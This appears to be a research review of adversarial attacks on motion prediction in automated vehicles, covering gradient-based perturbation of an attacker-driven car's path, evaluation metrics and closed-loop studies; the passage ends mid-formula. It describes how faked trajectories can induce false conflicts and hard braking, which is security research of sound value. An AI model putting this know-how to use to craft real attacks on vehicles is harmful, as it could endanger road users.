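# From forecasting error to driving harm: attacks on motion prediction in automated vehicles

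## How a predicted path becomes a driving decision

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle (AV) depends on these forecasts because a path that is clear now may not be clear in three seconds. A learned model, called the predictor, produces the forecasts from road users' recent positions and often a map. The planner then uses the forecasts to choose the AV's path and speed.

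Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed that an attacker can more than double a predictor's average forecasting error by driving a car along a slightly altered path. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated trajectory prediction among the threats to machines that plan their own movements. A larger forecasting error does not necessarily cause a driving error, because a planner may, depending on its design, brake for a false forecast, steer around it, or not use it at all.

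### From tracked positions to the brakes

Many practical driving systems split the work into modules. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) explains that this design remains popular, despite progress with single networks trained end to end, because it is easier to interpret, validate and develop. *INTERACT* (2026) still describes perception, prediction, planning and control as the predominant sequence of modules.

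A cycle begins when perception software finds each road user in the camera and lidar (laser ranging) data and puts a box around it. The software links the boxes over time to produce a short history of each road user's positions, headings and speeds, which is the predictor's main input. Apollo 6.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, uses two seconds of history at ten positions a second. On nuScenes, a widely used dataset of urban driving, predictors usually take four positions at half-second intervals and output the next twelve, which cover six seconds. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) points out that the histories in a real car contain sensing errors, which most prediction benchmarks leave out.

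Planning usually has several layers. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into path planning, which finds a route from origin to destination; behaviour planning, which picks a manoeuvre such as yielding or changing lane; and motion planning, which turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory the car can physically follow. A controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later, when new positions arrive.

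The repetition gives the AV a chance to recover. A forecast that is wrong once and right half a second later may cause only brief, light braking, so an attacker who wants a crash will often have to keep the forecasts wrong over several cycles. In this design, the AV can react to the forecasts, but the forecasts don't account for what the AV is about to do. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) note in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* that this can make driving overly conservative. It also means that a false forecast looks the same to the planner as a true one.

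### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

Let $y_t$ be a road user's true position at step $t$, $\hat y_t$ the predicted position, and $T$ the number of steps in the forecast. Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert .$$

Both come out in metres. ADE averages the error over the whole forecast and FDE takes only the last point.

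One past can lead to several futures, which complicates the scoring. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching an intersection in a lane marked for both straight travel and left turns. Modern predictors therefore output several possible paths, called modes, usually with a probability for each. Benchmarks score them by the best of $K$ forecasts, with $K$ commonly 1 or 6:

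$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{(k)}_t-y_t\rVert .$$

The final-error version, minFDE, takes the smallest endpoint error among the $K$ paths. Papers define the average-error version slightly differently. *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023), which uses Waymo's motion benchmark, takes the minimum of the averaged errors, as above, whereas *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) picks the path with the smallest endpoint error and averages the error along it.

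Miss rate is the share of cases in which every forecast differs from the actual path by more than a set threshold, so it means little unless that threshold is stated. The threshold is often 2 m at the endpoint, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024) also uses a dataset with separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error.

Under best-of-$K$ scoring, a predictor can output five absurd paths and one correct one and still receive an error of zero. Some benchmarks therefore add a penalty when the predictor gives its closest path a low probability. The Brier version of minFDE, one of the metrics in *SHARP* (2026), adds $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is that probability. If the correct path had a probability of only 0.3, the penalty would be 0.49, which is mild given that a planner that uses only the most probable path could be following a wrong one.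 In their attack experiments, Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable path, even for a predictor that outputs several.

Displacement error also has no direction. Three metres towards the AV and three metres away from it count the same.

### What the planner does with the forecast

The simplest planners follow a lane. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000, takes a lane's centre line as given and sets only the acceleration along it. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give a formula for it that, multiplied out, reads

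$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2,$$

where $v$ is the AV's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ a safety margin, $a$ the acceleration limit and $\delta$ an exponent that the engineer chooses. At the target speed the first two terms cancel. If the gap then shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term equals $4a$, and with $a$ at 1 m/s² the AV brakes at 4 m/s².

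That formula does not use forecasts, so a manipulated forecast can affect such a planner only if another part of the software uses predicted paths to decide which vehicle counts as the one ahead.

Planners that minimize a cost are more exposed. They put a price on closeness to other road users, harsh braking, slow progress and so on, and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. One planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested solves

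$$u^*=\arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\lVert \omega_i\,c_i(u,Y)\rVert^2,$$

with $u$ the sequence of control inputs, $Y$ the predicted paths of the other vehicles, $c_i$ the separate costs and $\omega_i$ their weights. A false path in $Y$ alters the costs. It alters the driving only as far as it moves the cheapest choice, and a false path on an empty side of the road may not move it at all.

Dauner and colleagues' planner, PDM-Closed, combines lane following with this kind of comparison. It forecasts every road user at constant velocity for eight seconds and builds 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three sideways offsets. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best would collide within two seconds, the planner applies an emergency brake instead. When Dauner and colleagues removed the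 forecasts, the driving score in simulation fell from 92 to 86 out of 100. These forecasts were not learned, but if an engineer replaced them with a neural predictor, an attacker could then trigger the emergency brake directly by corrupting the predictions.

Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimizes a short stretch of future. *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the procedure: simulate different control inputs with a model of the car's motion, find the cheapest sequence that respects the limits, apply only the first input, discard the rest and start again. Bouzidi and colleagues give the general form

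$$\min_{z,u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}J_k(z_k,u_k)+J_N(z_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),\ z_k\in\mathcal Z,\ u_k\in\mathcal U .$$

Here $z_k$ is the AV's state at step $k$ (position, heading, speed), $u_k$ is the control input, $J$ is the cost and $f$ is the motion model. The sets $\mathcal Z$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and inputs, and planners usually use predicted paths to exclude positions from $\mathcal Z$. The planner in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020) keeps the AV outside an ellipse around each predicted position, large enough to cover the forecast's error bound. One of the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested instead uses a cost that penalizes being close to the predicted paths.

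Under attack, a hard limit closes off road that may in fact be empty, whereas a soft cost only penalises using it, so the planner can still drive there if every other option is worse. Freedom to steer also matters, because a planner tied to the centre of its lane can respond to a false forecast only by changing speed, while one that can leave the lane may swerve.

### Tests with and without feedback

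Much of the evidence on planners comes from simulation, and results depend heavily on how the simulation runs. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which has 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities and supports both main kinds of test. In its open-loop test, the AV repeats the recorded human drive whatever the planner outputs, and the score is the distance between the plan and the human's path. In its closed-loop test, the plan moves the simulated car, so a mistake in one cycle changes the situation in the next.

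Attack studies sometimes use "open loop" in a different sense. In *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the AV makes a single six-second plan under attack and follows it to the end without correction. In the closed-loop version, it replans every half second. A nuPlan open-loop test cannot produce a collision because the AV never follows its plan. An open-loop test like AdvDO's can, but it probably overstates the harm because a real AV would correct its plan along the way.

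A simulator also needs rules for the other traffic. If it replays recorded motion, the other cars ignore the AV. This keeps experiments comparable, but once the AV departs from the recording, other cars may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that announced the benchmark, acknowledged this problem. It is serious for attacks that make the AV brake, because the car behind cannot brake in response, so a rear-end collision in the simulator may be one that an attentive driver would have avoided.

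Reactive traffic responds to the AV, usually by the IDM rule. Dauner and colleagues found these vehicles unrealistically passive, and in nuPlan the rule covers only vehicles, so pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. A vehicle following the rule also brakes as soon as the gap ahead starts to close, without a human's reaction delay, so simulations with IDM traffic may well undercount rear-end collisions. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule with learned driver models that behave in more varied ways.

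### The basic attack

In the standard set-up, the attacker controls one vehicle near the AV, called the adversarial vehicle, and drives it along a path that differs slightly from a normal one. The AV's perception system correctly detects this vehicle's positions throughout, but the predictor uses them to predict the wrong path.

Finding the path is an optimization problem. If $x$ is the vehicle's normal recent path and $\Delta$ the change to it, the attacker looks for

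$$\max_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t(x+\Delta)-y_t\rVert\quad\text{with } x+\Delta \text{ drivable and close to } x .$$

To maximize ADE, Zhang and colleagues start from a random change to the path and run the predictor on the altered path. They compute how the error responds to each coordinate (the gradient) and shift the coordinates in the direction that increases it, for up to 100 rounds. In every round they scale the change down until no position moves by more than 1 m and speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. The 1 m limit keeps a car about 1.7 m wide inside a lane about 3.7 m wide. Across ten pairings of predictor and dataset, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average.

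A real car may not have been able to follow those paths. Accelerations calculated from positions half a second apart are unreliable. Cao and colleagues found values above 20 m/s² in nuScenes, about twice what a top sports car can manage. Their own method, AdvDO, changes the vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path instead of its coordinates, and passes both through a simple model of vehicle motion. They also reran the earlier attack with realistic limits. The original version had raised the ADE of the predictor AgentFormer, used with a map, from 1.83 m to 2.34 m. With the limits corrected, it raised ADE only to 1.88 m, while AdvDO raised it to 3.39 m. At least on this dataset, some of the first attack's strength thus came from motion that no car could perform, but the predictor was also vulnerable to realistic motion.

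An attack is harder to sustain over time because one continuous path has to mislead a series of forecasts. On Apolloscape, an urban traffic dataset, Zhang and colleagues raised ADE by 239% when they attacked a single forecast and by 142% when they attacked every forecast over three seconds. A search that used only the predictor's outputs did about as well as the gradient method, which requires access to the predictor's internals. The attacker must also guess how surrounding traffic will move, but in a test on one predictor, attacks based on such guesses kept 95% of their effect.

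### False conflicts and missed conflicts

The basic objective does not refer to the AV. Whether the resulting error matters depends on where the false path lies relative to the AV's own. A useful concept here is the conflict point, which Bouzidi and colleagues define as a place where two paths cross or merge. If road users 1 and 2 are at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from it and travel at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, their arrival times differ by $|d_1/v_1-d_2/v_2|$. The conflict is more urgent when this difference is smaller.

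A false conflict is a predicted crossing that would never happen. The AV may brake or swerve unnecessarily, and the danger then comes mostly from traffic behind or beside it. In a missed conflict, the forecast misses a real crossing, so the AV keeps its speed and reacts late. Zhang and colleagues constructed cases of both with nearly the same method, which pushes the forecast in a chosen direction instead of maximizing error in general.

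Studies measure the consequences in several ways:

- Required deceleration is the braking needed to stop within the available distance. From speed $v$ and over distance $d$ it equals $v^2/2d$.
- Time to collision, as nuPlan defines it, is the time until the AV and another object would meet if both kept their present speed and heading. It depends on actual motion, so a false forecast affects it only after the AV has responded.
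- Plan change is the difference between the AV's plans with and without the false forecast. Planning-aware metrics build on a related idea and weight each prediction error by its effect on the plan.
- Off-road driving means that part of the AV leaves the drivable area.
- Simulated collisions are the plainest measure, but benchmarks differ in which ones they count. The nuPlan score does not penalize an AV for being hit from behind, so an attack that causes a rear-end crash by forcing a sudden stop could leave the collision score untouched.

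Displacement error is a poor guide to how a false forecast will affect the AV's driving, as a small example shows. An AV travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A neighbouring vehicle slightly ahead drives straight on in the next lane, whose centre is 3.7 m from the centre of the AV's lane. One false forecast has the neighbour drifting steadily towards the AV's lane, and another has it drifting away at the same rate. Over six steps, the errors in both forecasts are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 m, so both have an ADE of 1.75 m and an FDE of 3 m, and both count as misses under the 2 m rule. The errors are also the same if the forecast has the neighbour going straight but it actually drifts steadily 3 m sideways into the AV's lane.

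| Neighbour's real path | Forecast | ADE | FDE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Drifts 3 m towards the AV | 1.75 m | 3 m | False conflict |
| Straight on | Drifts 3 m away from the AV | 1.75 m | 3 m | No conflict |
| Moves 3 m towards the AV | Straight on | 1.75 m | 3 m | Missed conflict |

If both cars are 1.7 m wide, the forecast towards the AV puts their centres 0.7 m apart, so they would overlap by 1 m if they drew level. The forecast away from the AV leaves a 5 m gap between the cars, so the AV does not need to change its plan.

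How hard the AV brakes for the false conflict depends on the distance and the planner. Apollo's planning code, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, tries to stop the AV short of the crossing point. At 15 m/s, stopping within 25 m takes $15^2/(2\times 25)=4.5$ m/s², which is firm braking. Stopping within 15 m takes 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop. If the brakes act half a second late, the AV travels another 7.5 m first, and the two figures rise to 6.4 and 15 m/s². The second is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A planner that only opened a gap would brake less, and a plain IDM planner would not brake at all, because it responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane.

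## Whether displacement error predicts driving quality

Two forecasts with the same displacement error can lead to very different driving, as in the example of the neighbouring car. But over thousands of ordinary forecasts, such differences might average out and predictors with lower errors still produce better driving. Researchers can test this without an attacker by connecting several predictors to the same planner and comparing how the AV drives with each one.

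### Eight predictors and two planners

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with eight predictors. Two extrapolate from a road user's current velocity or acceleration, and two look up similar past paths and copy what happened next. The other four are neural networks: LSTM, Social LSTM, HiVT and LaneGCN.

They paired each predictor with two planners. RVO picks a speed that avoids collisions over a short time and treats every forecast as certain. DESPOT searches through possible sequences of actions and accounts for uncertainty and how others may react to the AV. Both planners control only speed, while a separate controller steers along a fixed 50 m path, so a bad forecast could make the AV brake or speed up but not swerve.

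The drives took place in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real-world maps with dense traffic of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, all of whom react to the AV. Tran and colleagues ran 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. Their driving score is the average of three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- safety, from the share of time steps in which the AV was within 1 m of another road user
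- efficiency, from its average speed
- comfort, from its jerk (the rate of change of acceleration).

The researchers counted near approaches because DESPOT rarely had real collisions. The score therefore rewards brisk, smooth driving at a distance from other road users, and provides little information about crashes.

Tran and colleagues measured each predictor's error on a fixed dataset of about 60,000 scenarios recorded in SUMMIT, most of which they also used to train the predictors. They measured it again during the drives, while the predictor's own forecasts guided the AV. Both sets of data came from the same simulator, so unfamiliar roads or traffic habits are unlikely to explain a difference between the two errors.

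If driving quality fell linearly as displacement error rose, the correlation between them would be −1. Tran and colleagues plot the correlations without giving their values, but they list how much various factors change them. The correlations below assume that the total in that list is the distance to −1.

| Error measure | With RVO | With DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on the fixed dataset | about 0 | +0.65 |
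| minADE on the fixed dataset | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE during driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With eight predictors, a correlation's magnitude must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.77 does. The +0.65, which would mean that worse forecasts improve driving, may well be due to chance. Measuring error during actual drives shifts the correlation substantially in the expected direction for both planners, though even Tran and colleagues call the result for DESPOT unsatisfactory.

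They attribute 77% of the discrepancy under RVO, and 70% under DESPOT, to the difference between recorded and interactive driving. These percentages are shares of the correlation's distance from −1, and they overlap with the shares for other factors. Under RVO, scoring the best of several modes instead of a single forecast closed 70% of that distance by itself. Counting only the road users who might affect the AV's plan helped much less, moving the correlation by 0.17 under RVO and 0.20 under DESPOT.

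### Why error changes when the AV drives

A predictor's output can't change what happens in a recording, but in a live drive it affects the AV's plan and therefore its motion, to which other road users respond. The predictor therefore influences the trajectories that researchers score it against.

In traffic, unlike on a recording, other road users react to how the AV acts on a forecast. Tran and colleagues call this difference the dynamics gap. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a cyclist will cut in front of the AV. On a recording, the cyclist rides straight on and the forecast counts as an error. In traffic, the AV may slow down and leave space, and the cyclist may then move into it, which makes the forecast correct. The AV's actions can also make prediction harder, because failing to yield may force others into sudden manoeuvres.

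The same gap affects attack studies. Attacks that maximize ADE on recorded data push predictions away from the recorded future, but that future may no longer occur once the AV brakes.

The predictor's running time also matters, because a planner that waits for forecasts has less time to search. DESPOT is especially sensitive to this because it needs many forecasts for each plan. Tran and colleagues ran it in real time and again with the simulator slowed thirtyfold, which gave it more time to search.

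| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score in real time | Driving score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, constant velocity beat every neural network by a wide margin. With the extra time, the LSTM overtook it and HiVT nearly caught up. The correlation between driving quality and error during the drive also weakened as the time limit got shorter. Slow computation is therefore part of the reason that accuracy seemed not to improve driving, and faster hardware should reduce this effect.

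### Weighting errors by the slope of a planning cost

Researchers have designed planning-aware metrics to track driving quality more closely than displacement error does. Two early ones work differently, and later attack studies report both kinds of score.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, wanted a score that did not depend on one particular planner. Companies use different planners, and a planner that needs forecasts in a certain format would favour the predictors that supply it. They therefore used a planning cost, which many planners could minimize in different ways. It is a weighted sum of features such as progress, control effort and closeness to others:

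$$c=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s,u,\hat y),$$

where $s$ is the current state of the AV and the traffic, $u$ the AV's control input and $\hat y$ the forecast. They learned the weights $\theta_i$ from example drives, using a method that looks for weights under which the observed driving is locally the cheapest option.

If the forecast shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the cost changes by approximately

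$$c(\hat y+\delta)-c(\hat y)\approx\nabla_{\hat y}c\cdot\delta .$$

The length of the gradient, $g=\lVert\nabla_{\hat y}c\rVert$, is therefore the largest change in cost per metre of shift. A high $g$ means that the AV's cost is sensitive to that road user's forecast position. The planning-informed version of ADE multiplies each road user's error by a weight based on $g$ and averages over all $n$ road users:

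$$\mathrm{PI\text{-}ADE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} f_a\,\mathrm{ADE}_a,\qquad f_a=1+\max(0,\;g_a-g_a^{\text{true}}),$$

where $g_a^{\text{true}}$ is the sensitivity at the road user's real path. Ivanovic and Pavone also suggest other choices of $f$, but this is the one in their numerical example.

In that example, the AV approaches another vehicle head-on. One forecast has the other vehicle veering into the AV's path and the second has it steering away. Both have an ADE of 0.075. The sensitivities are 0.90 for the dangerous forecast, 0.21 for the harmless one and 0.57 for the true path. The dangerous forecast therefore gets a weight of $1+0.33=1.33$ and scores 0.100, while the harmless one gets a weight of 1 and stays at 0.075. The dangerous forecast's score is a third higher than the harmless one's. Ivanovic and Pavone put the difference at 25%, which is how much lower the harmless score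 is.

The earlier example of the neighbouring car, whose lane centre is 3.7 m from the AV's, brings out the method's limits. Let the collision cost be $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the centres of the two cars. This has the same bell shape as Ivanovic and Pavone's collision terms, with a weight and width chosen for easy arithmetic. Its slope is

$$g=d\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

If the cars are side by side at the last point of the forecast, the slope at that point is 0.004 with the neighbour at its true position, 3.7 m away. If the forecast instead has the neighbour drifting 3 m towards the AV, $d$ is 0.7 m and the slope there is 0.55.

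| Neighbour's real path | Forecast | Slope at forecast | Weight | ADE | PI-ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Drifts 3 m away from the AV | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 m | 1.75 |
| Straight on | Drifts 3 m towards the AV | 0.55 | 1.54 | 1.75 m | 2.70 |
| Straight on | Drifts 3.7 m, right onto the AV's path | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.16 m | 2.16 |
| Moves 3 m towards the AV | Straight on | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 m | 1.75 |

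In the top two rows, the false conflict now scores worse than the harmless error, as Ivanovic and Pavone intended. The third forecast puts the neighbour exactly where the AV will be, but it scores better than the one that stops 0.7 m short. This is because the cost peaks at the AV's position, and the slope at a peak is zero. A wider bell curve would move the steepest point, but the slope at the centre would still be zero.

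The last row is a missed conflict, and it gets no extra weight. The formula raises the weight only when the forecast is more sensitive than the truth, and here the forecast position is far from the AV, where the slope is almost zero. With this choice of $f$, the score can emphasise false conflicts but not missed ones, which may be more dangerous.

In a longer version, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), Ivanovic and Pavone learned a cost from 128 nuScenes scenes of human driving. Minimizing it reproduced the human drives with average maximum errors of about 0.6 m in each direction. The most likely forecasts of the predictor Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles to which the cost was most sensitive. However, the weight on closeness to others' current positions was 11.9, compared with 0.24 for closeness to their predicted positions, so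 forecasts contributed little to the cost. Ivanovic and Pavone did not test whether predictors with better scores led to better driving when connected to a planner.

### When the plan jumps

The slope of the cost for one option also does not show when a planner will switch to another. A planner chooses among separate options, such as going ahead or yielding, and it can switch abruptly when the cost of one falls below the cost of the other.

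Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, illustrate perception errors with a cone on the road, and the same arithmetic applies to a forecast. An AV 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide. The cone is between 2 and 3 m to the left of the centre, but the perception software places it between 0 and 1 m to the left. Driving on has a cost of 10 if the AV would hit the cone and 0 otherwise, while a hard stop always has a cost of 5. The AV would continue if it had the cone's true position, but the false position raises the calculated cost of driving on from 0 to 10, so it brakes hard.

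As the estimated position moves gradually from the true place to the false one, the expected cost of driving on stays at 0 while the cone is clear of the AV's path. It then rises to 10 over a single metre, and the AV switches to a hard stop when the cost passes 5. Once the estimate lies wholly within the AV's path, the slope is zero because small further shifts don't change the cost, even though the error has already caused the hard stop.

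Li and Yang propose measuring how much an error changes the comparison between actions. They split the error into a part that changes the difference in expected value between going and stopping and a part that leaves it unchanged. In the cone example, the first part accounts for a third of the error's squared size. Their measure deals with the jump directly, but it requires the values that a particular planner assigns to its options, a dependence that Ivanovic and Pavone wanted to avoid.

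### Comparing the plans themselves

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) accepted that dependence in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. Their metric runs the same planner twice, once with the true objects around the AV and once with the detected ones, and measures how much the plan changes. They designed it for object detection, but the same comparison works with true and predicted paths.

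The reference planner is a neural network. Its input is a map and the positions of surrounding objects over the past two seconds. For each of 16 moments over the next four seconds, it outputs a grid of squares 0.3 m wide, with a probability that the AV will be in each. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million recorded paths of cars in nuScenes. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

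$$\mathrm{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}\sum_{x}P_\Delta(x)\,\ln\frac{P_\Delta(x)}{Q_\Delta(x)},$$

where $P_\Delta(x)$ is the probability of position $x$ at future moment $\Delta$ given the true objects, and $Q_\Delta(x)$ is the same probability given the detected ones. If the detections are perfect, the two grids are identical and the score is zero.

Take a single moment and only two possible positions, one for going and one for stopping. With the true objects, the planner gives 0.9 to going and 0.1 to stopping. A false conflict changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is

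$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx1.15 .$$

If the planner should assign a probability of 0.2 to going and 0.8 to stopping, but a missed conflict changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 1.36. The metric therefore counts missed conflicts as well as false ones. It also captures the jump from going to yielding, because it compares finished plans.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with people's judgement by asking online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, in 75 scenes where PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score ranked the two sets differently. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is decent evidence that PKL matches ordinary intuitions about danger, but nobody tested the detections in driving, and the workers' comments suggest that some of them misunderstood the task.

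The score is only as reliable as the reference planner. On recorded drives, the square the planner rated most probable was correct 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 m from the AV's true position. If the planner has not learned to react to, say, a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, its plan will be the same with and without that pedestrian, and the score will be zero however serious the mistake.

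The planner also isn't given a destination. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that it may therefore be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection. Suppose it gives each turn a probability of 0.5, and a false obstacle on the left road changes the probabilities to 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right. The score is then 0.51, even though an AV whose route goes right would have driven the same way.

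Even with a perfect planner, the size of a change in the plan does not measure the harm it causes. Li and Yang compare an AV that makes a long detour around a nonexistent cone with one that moves slightly to the right and hits a real cone. The detour changes the plan far more, but the collision is much worse. A forecast can also use up the AV's safety margin without changing its path, which comparing only the final paths would miss.

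### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports Tran and colleagues' finding that error on a fixed dataset is a poor way to rank predictors by the driving quality they produce. Their finding that error measured during driving works much better is less certain.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer predictors in 50 nuPlan scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the AV had to interact with another road user. The predictors were MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, a smaller version of each, and a simple kinematic method that extends current motion. The study used two planners. MPCC follows only the most probable forecast, while RBMPCC prepares for several. They measured driving quality with nuPlan's score, which here ranges from 0 to 1.

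| Predictor | minADE during the drives | Score with MPCC | Score with RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Small MTR | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Kinematic | 1.52 m or more | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Wayformer had the lowest error of the learned predictors but not the best driving score with either planner. The small MTR, with 86% fewer parameters than the original, did as well or better. With MPCC, even the kinematic method matched MTR's score, although its collision rate of 18% was the highest of all. Even with perfect forecasts, MPCC collided in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for RBMPCC.

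Displacement error remained an unreliable guide to driving quality in this study, even when measured during the drives. This does not directly contradict the 2023 result, because Bouzidi and colleagues used replayed traffic, which removes the AV's influence on others and hence much of the dynamics gap. They also tested only 50 scenes, so a difference of two percentage points in collision rate is a single crash.

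The two studies disagree about temporal consistency, meaning how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link with driving quality. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it mattered for MPCC, which scored worst with Autobot, whose forecasts changed much more between moments than those of MTR or Wayformer. A planner that follows only the most probable path has to replan whenever that path changes, so an attack that makes forecasts unstable could do more harm than expected from its ADE.

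In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested MTR, Autobot and Wayformer with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes and scored the driving on collisions, jerk and travel time. Lower ADE went with worse overall driving scores, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40, though the correlation between ADE and collisions was close to zero. The correlations appear to be calculated across scenes for one predictor at a time, however, and scenes differ in difficulty. In a traffic jam, cars barely move, so forecasting errors are small, but the AV's journey is also slow. Such scenes could produce the correlation with worse driving even if greater accuracy does no harm.

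*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related but separate question, whether scores for the AV's own planned path predict driving quality. It compares published open-loop results with driving scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic. For seven driving systems, displacement error had no significant correlation with the driving score. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, while the figures it lists give about −0.14, but neither is distinguishable from zero with so few systems.

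A safety-aware open-loop score predicted driving quality much better. The benchmark NAVSIM gives a plan credit for progress, time to collision and comfort, then multiplies the result by factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Across eight systems, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for the collision factor, probably because all eight systems scored above 97% on collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision factor but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

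The main counter-evidence comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The researchers trained models of one design at many sizes, fine-tuned them to plan the AV's path, and ran them in 30-second simulations with a mix of replayed and reactive traffic. Displacement error and closed-loop failures both fell as training computation increased. The researchers argue that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective all at once, which could hide the benefit of accuracy.

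This objection is fair, and it limits the 2023 finding to comparisons between different designs. But the Waymo models output the AV's path directly, so the experiment did not test how a separate planner responds to a bad forecast. The experiment also counted making much more or much less progress than the human driver as a failure, so its closed-loop measure depends partly on similarity to recorded driving.

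*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 review, adds that open-loop scores often penalize a valid alternative to what the human driver did. The review recommends backing any claim about driving with both a score from recorded data and a closed-loop test in reactive traffic.

Prediction errors may still be harmful. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers to read driving networks' predictions about nearby vehicles, and the networks' own plans, from their internal activity. When they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, the plan often moved to a safer path. They measured this inside the networks, not in completed drives, but it is direct evidence that a wrong prediction can cause a worse plan. In near-collisions, the networks often formed the relevant prediction too late.

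Correlations among ordinary predictors also cover a narrow range of errors. In Bouzidi and colleagues' drives, the learned predictors' average errors differed by only about 0.3 m, and driving with RBMPCC did not deteriorate until the error in a scene passed roughly 1.3 m. Attacks can push errors well beyond that, as AdvDO did with AgentFormer. An attacker can also choose the direction of the error, whereas ordinary errors fall on both sides of the true path. A planner that copes with ordinary errors may still brake hard if a forecast puts another car in its lane.

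## A faked lane change that makes the AV brake hard

An attacker who wants an AV to brake needs the AV's forecast to be wrong in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2022 attack to push forecasts in a chosen direction, and they worked out how an AV would respond to some of the false forecasts. Later studies use their attack as a baseline.

### Choosing the direction of the error

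Besides ADE and FDE, Zhang and colleagues measured a forecast's average deviation in four directions: left, right, ahead and behind. With $y_t$ for the true position and $\hat y_t$ for the predicted one, the deviation is

$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-y_t)\cdot r_t ,$$

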